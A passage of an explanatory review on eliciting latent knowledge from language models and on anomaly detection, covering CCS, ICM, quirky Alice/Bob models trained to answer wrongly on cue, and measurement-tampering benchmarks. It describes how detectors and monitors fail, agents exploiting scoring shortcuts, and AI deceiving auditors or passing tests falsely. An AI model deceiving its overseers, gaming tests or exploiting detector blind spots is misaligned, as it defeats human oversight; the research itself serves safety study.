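The gap is also smaller than it looks when there are few training questions. Schouten and Bloem (2025) note in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that a dataset can easily have fewer samples than an activation has dimensions. A linear probe can then usually fit almost any combination of answers to the training questions. Most of these fits would fail on new questions, but one that matches something the model represents, such as Alice's opinion, could work on them too.

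Another participant questioned the choice of Chinchilla, because a model trained only to predict human text may have no knowledge of its own, separate from that of the writers it simulates. The authors agreed that this was a significant limitation. They had wanted to study models further trained as agents, but ran into problems with CCS first. They also expected simulated knowledge to show up in agents.

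### What the consistency term contributes

In the original results, PCA gained almost three points over calibrated prompting, compared with four for CCS, even though PCA has no consistency term. One reason is that pairing the data already enforces much of the consistency rule. PCA classifies the difference $x^+ - x^-$, which changes sign when the two versions are swapped, so any direction gives opposite answers for the two orders.

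Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They take this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect. The agreement is weak evidence by itself, because two methods that both tracked truth would also agree this often if they failed on the same hard questions.

Schouten and Bloem tested the terms directly by removing one at a time. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS does well:

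| Training objective | Accuracy across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 87% to 100% |
| Confidence only | 81% to 100% |
| Consistency only | 60% to 70% |

Consistency therefore did little to find the right direction, at least on these datasets. The consistency-only probe still didn't work when other means kept it from outputting 0.5 everywhere, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that output. Schouten and Bloem found that the term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In paired data, the contrast between the two members of a pair is often one of these directions.

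They argue that the right quantity is consistency relative to this variation. Along a direction where the activations barely vary, all outputs are close to 0.5 and satisfy the rule for free. One of their replacements for the CCS loss looks for the direction $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i \left(\theta \cdot (x_i^+ + x_i^-)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left[(\theta \cdot x_i^+)^2 + (\theta \cdot x_i^-)^2\right]}.$$

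The ratio is 0 if the two versions always have opposite values, 1 if their values are uncorrelated, and 2 if they are identical. The minimum has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random start. This matters because CCS results can vary greatly between runs, as the research group EleutherAI noted while developing its own successor to the method. On one dataset, Schouten and Bloem found a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across 30 runs of CCS.

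The exact solution also ranks the other directions by how well they separate the pairs, which gives researchers a label-free warning sign. If only one direction stands out, the pairs probably differ in one main way. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. However, identifying what the two directions tracked required examining the examples and their labels. A single dominant direction could also still track an irrelevant feature, such as the word "banana".

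Researchers continue to build on CCS. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses it as the basis for new measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is.

### Adding more logic

When Farquhar and colleagues announced their results, they said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in implementing alignment strategies. They leaned towards the same view of unsupervised consistency methods in general, with 70% confidence.

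The lower figure leaves room for stricter rules, which eliminate some bad solutions. Suppose we add the six statements that join two of the four earlier ones with "and". Negation alone allows $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways of labeling the ten statements true or false. If each joint statement must also be true exactly when both of its parts are, only $2^4 = 16$ remain. This rules out the animal feature, because "Cats are mammals and Oslo is in Spain" mentions an animal but "Oslo is in Spain" does not.

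More rules of logic can't reduce the 16, because the four basic statements are logically independent. One of the 16 is the truth, and another is the view of someone whose only mistake is thinking that sharks are mammals. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people and groups write. Each of these sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

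Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short or that anyone would know which item to pick. However, when they tried to show CCS finding the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance, they got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of the researchers were still 90 to 95% confident in the underlying hypothesis, and one was 75% confident.

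They would change their minds if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from knowledge it attributes to others. Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the paper, suggests using interpretability to look for such a difference.

### What would count as a belief

Researchers also need to say what they are looking for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

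Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Testing it requires labels, which have to come from settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. One such property, suggested by Herrmann and Levinstein, is "most Westerners believe it". Another may be agreement with most of the training text, which is how *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes the simple notion of truth that models encode. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on labelled statements without negations. On common facts, adding negated statements cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

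Coherence requires a model's answers to follow the rules of logic and probability and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence is the easiest requirement to test without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein agree with Farquhar and colleagues that too many structures other than truth pass such tests.

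The stars example also shows a problem with the CCS loss. A sensible model would give "even" a probability of about 0.5, but the confidence term penalises that answer and rewards a probe for giving a probability near 0 or 1. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using questions like this to check calibration. A researcher could do so without labels, since the check only requires questions that nobody could answer.

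Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works for every subject, from geography to arithmetic. A researcher can test part of this without labels by training CCS separately on two subjects and comparing the directions. Showing that a shared direction tracks truth in both subjects requires labels. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. But if they also chose the better orientation for each test set in this experiment, a direction that reversed between subjects would still have counted as a success. For Herrmann and Levinstein, such a reversal would violate uniformity.

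They see weak evidence against uniformity in current models, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision.

The fourth requirement, use, is that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. Researchers can test this by intervening on the representation. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model should recommend the $75 one. The researcher has to know what would follow from the belief, but not whether the belief is true, so the test could extend to questions without known answers. For example, a researcher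 could push a model towards representing a patch as dangerous and check whether the model advises against releasing the patch.

Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it is hard to test for a belief by looking at a model's behavior, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other aims. If a model comes to represent a patch as dangerous, an honest model should warn the user, while a deceptive one might recommend the patch more strongly. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of model they have can't say in advance which result would confirm that the representation is a belief.

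## Known answers as a substitute for unknown ones

Nobody has correct labels for patches whose flaws reviewers would miss, so researchers test elicitation methods on questions people can answer. They run each method without the answers, then use the answers only to score its output.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM looks for a set of labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. It uses the model's output, whereas CCS uses its activations. ICM did so well on this kind of test that its developers suspected they had accidentally trained on the answers.

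If $D$ is a dataset together with the labels the search has chosen, the search tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j).$$

The first sum is called mutual predictability. Its term for each example $x_i$ is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the label $y_i$, given all the other examples and their labels. In the second sum, $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other (for example, if they mark two different answers to one maths problem as correct) and 0 otherwise.

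For 100 labels that the model predicts with probability 0.9 each, the first sum is −10.5. For 100 random labels that it predicts with probability 0.5, the sum is −69.3. But the model can also predict labels easily if they are all the same, which is why the score penalises contradictions. The penalty is small. With $\alpha = 50$, a contradictory pair costs 2 points, and raising a single label's probability from 0.90 to 0.94 more than makes up for it. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

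1. It labels about eight examples at random and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries each consistent combination for the pair and prefers the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls over time, so the search accepts fewer bad changes later on.

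The search repeats the last three steps, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or put them in its prompt as examples. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on four tasks:

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human annotators' labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
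| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

The blog test comes closest to the intended use, because people identified a blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time. The answers could still be checked because the bloggers had stated their gender. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. They used it to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched one trained with human labels but was worse at maths and coding.

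ICM failed when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. Its labels were no better than guesses, because nothing about the task suggested that preference. The method can find a concept only if it is salient, meaning that the model readily uses it to interpret the examples.

This limitation also suggests how ICM could fail on a task about truth. Farquhar and colleagues showed that many features besides truth satisfy CCS's consistency rule, and Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the solution. Mutual predictability excludes features that the model can't predict, but a model may find Alice's opinion at least as easy to predict as the truth. Labels that followed her opinion could then score higher than correct labels.

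Coherent labels can help even when questions have no objectively correct answer. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to opinion data. On two survey benchmarks, ICM's labels worked about eight points better than equally accurate but less coherent labels.

### Simple methods and leaked answers

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its scores. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning a model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Another simple method, bootstrapping, puts the model's guesses into the next prompt as examples and repeats.

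These results suggest that the tasks mostly require the model to understand what kind of answer the researcher wants. They also make the claim "as good as correct labels" less impressive, because the comparison used fewer than 3,000 labels. With over ten times as many, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly did not improve.

On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule may have leaked some of the hidden labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, it required two answers to a question to have the same label exactly when their true labels matched. If every answer listed for a question was false, the rule in effect left the search two options, all true or all false. The search could easily settle on "all false" because the answers contradicted one another.

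### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization uses some labels. Researchers train a model or probe on questions that people can answer reliably, then apply it to harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured its success on hard questions by

$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

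Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none. If these accuracies are 66%, 70% and 50% respectively, training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that it recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, on questions ranging from primary-school science to college-level maths and physics. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of difficulty.

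Other results are less encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), training models on easy chess puzzles left them no better at hard ones, or slightly worse. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question is for such models. They split six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped mostly at neighbouring levels, and when the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than with no training.

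The two studies aren't directly comparable. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model with no training after pretraining, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which had less to gain from examples.

Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. A flaw that no reviewer can see may therefore be easy for the model to detect. If so, a large gap in difficulty isn't the main worry, but the model could still have become a human simulator that predicts what reviewers would conclude.

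### Three harder conditions

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested both approaches on datasets built to be less convenient. Using Llama models, they compared prompting with several kinds of probe, including CCS and PCA. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute, so their results don't directly show how well ICM would perform.

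The first tests added features that might be more salient than truth. On GSM8K, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than 2.

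The professor is artificial, but the team found similar failures with features that occur naturally. The LIAR dataset contains political statements checked by the site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method's predictions, except those of ensembles of PCA probes, matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

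The next condition was imbalance. A company looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, and this should be a problem for CCS and PCA because of how they normalise activations. Let $t_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is correct and −1 if it isn't, and suppose a direction $v$ encodes whether the answer at the end of the prompt is right. The "true" version of the claim then contains $t_i v$ and the "false" version $-t_i v$. Subtracting the average of each version leaves

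$$(t_i - \bar t)\,v \quad\text{and}\quad -(t_i - \bar t)\,v,$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of $t_i$. If all the claims are correct, or all are incorrect, both are zero and the probe has nothing to learn from. If 99% are correct, the variance along $v$ is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04 of what it would be with balanced data. PCA looks for the direction with the most variation, so it could easily miss this one.

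On GSM8K, probes trained only on correct solutions did do much worse. But CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. Perhaps the model represents incorrect solutions as wrong to varying degrees, from a slip in the last step to nonsense, while it represents correct solutions more uniformly. Some variation along $v$ would then survive the subtraction. Researchers could test this by comparing how widely a supervised probe's scores vary within each group.

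Imbalance caused more trouble on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of command sequences from AI agents, some of which download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, which *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary of the work, attributes to salient features such as answer length.

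A detector could also raise its score on the Ctrl-Z labels by recognising which model wrote the commands, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

The third condition was questions without a definite answer. The team mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give the political claims middling scores. If $G$ and $P$ are the scores on maths and politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure of relative confidence is

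$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14 (\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

A method that scores half the maths solutions 1, the other half −1 and every political claim 0 gets 100%. One that also scores political claims 1 or −1 gets 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method got less than 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapping treated all politically liberal answers as correct, while CCS instead separated maths from politics.

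### Ensembles and a few easy labels

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if a method finds several salient features, one of them will be truth. They combined up to 256 random probes or PCA directions into an ensemble. In one version, they added probes one at a time, reversing a probe's answers unless it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples. This has the same weakness as choosing outlier detectors by agreement, because if most of the probes partly track political leaning, the ensemble will too.

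Labels for easy questions offer a way to choose between the features. One method weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy questions, so that a probe with 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. Another trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus a supervised loss for the easy ones. But if professors know the answers to the easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, a probe that tracks what a professor thinks could do well on them too.

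The remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't avoid toxicity on the news comments.

### When nobody would notice

In all of these experiments, researchers had the labels, so they could see that a method had failed. A company without labels that wanted to know whether political statements were accurate might not notice that it had instead received a confident ranking by political leaning. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people used such a method to detect AIs breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, its failure could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

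Even deciding when to stop a search can require labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required the known answers, which someone using ICM on unanswered questions wouldn't have.

Repeated testing on known answers can also select methods that exploit the test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents develop ways to train a strong model using labels from a weak one. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked. On a maths task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On a coding task, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them. Some methods that relied on such patterns also passed tests on different, often harder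 questions, presumably because the patterns held there too.

One of the agents' best legitimate methods had closed 78% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained only half a point, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn a strong enough signal from the model, and that the idea may still work.

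*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that nobody can measure a method's performance on questions nobody can answer, so extending a result to them from answerable questions requires predicting how the method will generalise. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods like ICM succeed if the model's prior expectations approximate the process that generated the data, but the theory gives no way to check this condition. For unanswered questions, assuming this condition holds is close to assuming that the model already knows the answers.

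Questions whose answers become known later could provide better evidence. In an online discussion, Wen, the lead developer of ICM, noted that some tasks beyond human ability have obtainable answers, such as predicting the results of research. These tests are most informative when people were confidently wrong beforehand, because a method that predicts human opinion would then fail. The blog test lacks this property because people were mostly bad at guessing.

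The software company could run a similar test on old patches that passed review and later turned out to contain security holes. The model must not have seen any text about the holes in training. If the method rates these patches as more dangerous than similar ones in which no holes have been found, it has detected something the reviewers missed. That would be evidence that the method works on flaws that take a long time to find, but flaws that nobody ever finds might be different.

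## One planted test used by two fields

Researchers can't run experiments on flaws that nobody ever finds, but they can train a model to know the right answer and give a wrong one on cue. Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced such "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* in 2023, mainly to test whether a probe could recover the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. Researchers can also use these models to test whether an anomaly detector flags when the quirk is active, so latent knowledge elicitation and anomaly detection share this planted test.

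### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave them 96 quirky models. Every prompt contains a name. If the name is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. If it is Bob, the model learns to follow a faulty rule:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit of the true sum should be one higher, so 12 + 14 = 36 |
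| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | It depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |

Bob is therefore wrong in a systematic way, and sometimes right by accident.

Each question also has a difficulty score. In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The test combines a jump in difficulty with the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. A probe trained on truthful answers may track either the truth or the model's upcoming output, and only Bob's prompts separate the two.

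Like Hase and colleagues, the researchers measured success by the share of a gap recovered, but they measured the gap in AUROC. The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 at predicting the truth on hard questions. The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. The same method recovered 89% when the name changed but the difficulty didn't.

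These results depended on the probe's layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. To pick a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one where the probe did nearly as well on the kind of question it was trained on as it did at the best layer.

CCS, which doesn't need labels, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. On the model Mistral 7B, varying the style of the prompts cut its score from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's score fell from 87% to 83%.

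One reason for caution is that a quirky model has to give the correct answer whenever the name is Alice. It therefore needs a way to compute that answer, and it may do so before the name has any effect. A model that never has to output the truth might not represent it in a form that is as easy to extract.

### From latent knowledge to anomalies

Paul Christiano had already argued in 2022, in a post for the Alignment Research Center, that anomaly detection could solve the elicitation problem. For the diamond in the vault, Christiano proposed to tell a safe diamond from a fake or from tampering with the cameras, without translating the model's knowledge into human terms:

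1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts a diamond in these situations.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

If it doesn't, people should distrust the picture. The argument assumes that a robber can't steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera "for the normal reason". A perfect replica would look the same, but it would be there because the robber made it, not because diamonds tend to stay where they are.

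The collection might still include some tampering, so Christiano allows for a small share $\varepsilon$ of bad cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the collection could be the complete set of good reasons. A new case is suspicious if even one such set does not explain it.

Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95% of the cases, a lock stopped the thief in 4.5%, a guard dog stopped the thief in 0.4%, and someone had tampered with the cameras in 0.1%. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a set of reasons must cover 99% of the cases. It can leave out the tampering, so the method raises an alarm if someone tampers with the cameras again. It must include the lock, so the method raises no alarm when the lock stops a thief. But it can also leave out the dog, so the method raises a false alarm the next time the dog stops a thief.

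Christiano considers a related problem more severe. If the collection contains no attempted thefts, the method may flag a clever defence of the diamond as readily as tampering. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. When the diamond is safe, whether by luck or by a clever defence, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately.

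The proposal needs a definition of "explanation", which the center was still looking for. Its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. Most experiments have replaced the explanation with something much simpler, the statistics of a model's internals on a trusted set, and they flag inputs on which the internals look different.

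Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models. For each prompt, they combined the probe outputs from every layer into one vector. They fitted a Gaussian to these vectors on Alice's easy questions and scored other prompts by their Mahalanobis distance from it. The task was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and with the best probes the average AUROC was 0.95.

### The name gives it away

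EleutherAI, where Mallen had worked on the original experiment, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". The trusted set contained only Alice's prompts, so any prompt without her name would look unusual, regardless of how the model processed it.

This flaw matters much less in the elicitation test. The name doesn't indicate whether a particular sum is correct, so a probe can't score well by detecting the name. In anomaly detection, the planted structure is the same, but the name alone gives the correct answer, so a detector can use it as a shortcut.

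EleutherAI addressed this by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob. The model was trained on all 32 names and still had to represent which group each belonged to. A detector may pick up on that representation, but this seems fair because the representation is part of what switches the quirk on.

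*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared the two versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. The extra names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and on many tasks they made it much worse. The original 0.95 came from a different detector, but EleutherAI found that that detector also did significantly worse with more names.

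### Many detectors, two models

Johnston and colleagues then ran a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, and had to tell the two groups of names apart on hard questions. They differed in what they measured and how they scored it.

Some used activations directly. Others used the latents of an SAE, and one simply counted how many latents were active on a test input but had never been active on a trusted one. Attribution-based detectors instead looked at how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. For an attention head with activation $a$ and average activation $\bar a$, the effect of replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ is approximately

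$$(\bar a - a) \cdot \nabla_a\left(\text{logit}_{\text{Yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{No}}\right),$$

where the logits are the model's raw scores for the two answers. This is a fast approximation to patching every head in turn. The list of effects then replaces the activations as the vector in which the detector looks for outliers. In principle this is closer to what the field wants, because it describes how the model reached its answer and not just what was in its activations.

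The table gives average AUROCs for some of these detectors. Quantum entropy had an advantage over the others because it could also use the unlabeled test inputs to look for directions in which they varied more than the trusted set.

| What the detector used | Outlier score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
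| SAE latents | Count of new latents | – | 0.737 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations and unlabelled test inputs | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Attribution roughly tied with activations on Mistral and did worse on Llama. (The Mistral comparison slightly flatters attribution under the local outlier factor, because only its average includes the squaring task. On the nine tasks they share, it scores 0.837 against 0.846.)

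The averages hide very different results on different tasks. Averaged over detectors, the AUROCs were:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| City hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Review sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

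Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models, but on city population, detectors that did well on Mistral were no better than chance on Llama. Unusually, the right answer in the population task was "yes" for all the trusted questions and "no" for all of Alice's test questions. This was true for both models, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them.

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held out Llama, so this is a fairly good test of whether the methods carry over to a new model. Llama's quirks were weaker on non-arithmetic tasks, but the group still called the model "unambiguously quirky". It found the results discouraging and made further work on anomaly detection a lower priority.

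### Why the detectors fail together

The detectors tend to fail on the same tasks, which limits the benefit of trying many of them. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new SAE latents. These correlations concern which tasks are easy, so they don't prove that the detectors flag the same inputs. But they suggest that a researcher who ran all three and saw them agree would learn little more than from running one.

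Jenner had proposed anomaly detection as a practical way to evaluate SAEs, reasoning that if simple detectors improve when they use an SAE's latents, the latents have captured something useful. The detectors didn't improve here, but the SAEs were trained on Llama before it learned the quirks, so they may have lacked latents for whatever the fine-tuning changed.

The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60. On the implication task, the local outlier factor on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.513 with activations and 0.957 with attribution. Attribution was more often useful where activations failed than the reverse, but simply combining them did not improve results overall.

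What did predict success was how far apart the two groups of prompts were in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the groups' average activations divided by the total variance. When they scored activations by Mahalanobis distance, detection never worked well with $S$ below 0.01 and rarely worked badly with $S$ above 0.1. Unfortunately, computing $S$ requires knowing which prompts belong to Bob. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that didn't need this, and found that the total variance of the model's output scores explained only about 21% of the variation in separation.

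An example can also be far from the trusted set for more than one reason. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, the direction of greatest variation at layer 16 separated Bob's prompts from Alice's. The next direction separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. Both differences raise an outlier score, and only someone with the answer key can tell which one matters.

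The two fields may even benefit from different properties of the same model. A probe trained on Alice's prompts works on Bob's if the model represents the truth in the same way for both, while an anomaly detector works if the model's internals differ between them. A model can meet both conditions, since its internals may differ along directions other than the one representing the truth, but a model that processes both sets of prompts in mostly the same way would help the probe and hinder the detector. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, whereas Johnston and colleagues' detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of their two models. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a trend.

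### Checking that there was something to find

On the hemisphere, implication and science questions, training didn't teach Llama the quirk of answering differently for the two groups of names, so even a perfect detector should get an AUROC near 0.5 on those tasks. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded combinations of model and task without the quirk.

The published averages seem to include even the tasks on which the model hadn't learned the quirk. For example, Llama's 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations is the mean over all ten tasks listed in the paper's appendix. Without the three tasks on which Llama hadn't learned the quirk, it would be about 0.86. The detectors would still fail on city population and review sentiment, where Llama did learn the quirk, but they would look considerably better overall.

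This decision changes the average a lot, and it depends on the answer key. The researchers measured how quirky each model was by giving it the same questions under both names and comparing its answers with Alice's and Bob's labels. Someone with a real model couldn't make that comparison, so if a detector flagged nothing, they wouldn't know whether it had missed an anomaly or there was none.

Another complication is that the key records which name was in the prompt, not what the model did with it. Alice and Bob give the same answer to many questions. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations did about as well on those questions (0.828) as on the ones where they disagree (0.790), so the detector was not simply noticing wrong answers. It may have responded to the model applying Bob's rule even when the rule gave the right answer, or it may have recognised which group the name belonged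 to, and the test counts either as a success.

### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, planted a structure closer to Christiano's example. In one of their four datasets, each input is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then record the greatest shine found in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a typical case of tampering, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other lines of code falsify the other two measurements.

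The researchers have a trusted dataset, in which the measurements always match reality, and an untrusted one, in which they may not. They fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements, then try to distinguish real positives, where the diamond is still there, from fake ones. They score this by AUROC.

One technique uses cases where the measurements disagree, as well as the trusted set. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something like failed tampering has probably happened. The researchers train a probe to recognise such cases, then apply it to cases where all the measurements look good. This technique did better than any other on a dataset of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, but still far worse than a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of programs that may pass their tests without being correct, no technique closed much of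 the gap with the probe trained on true labels.

A trusted set can also mislead. When the researchers fitted a probe on trusted stories alone, its AUROC on the untrusted ones was well below 0.5, which means it separated real from fake positives but tended to score the fake ones higher.

This benchmark can serve both fields partly because the diamond data used for scoring excludes cases where the diamond is safe but someone has also tampered with a measurement. In those cases, someone eliciting latent knowledge would want the answer "safe", while an anomaly detector should raise an alarm. Roger and colleagues removed them so that methods of either type could do well. In the quirky models, the corresponding cases, where Bob is right, stay in and count as anomalies.

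### Functional attribution

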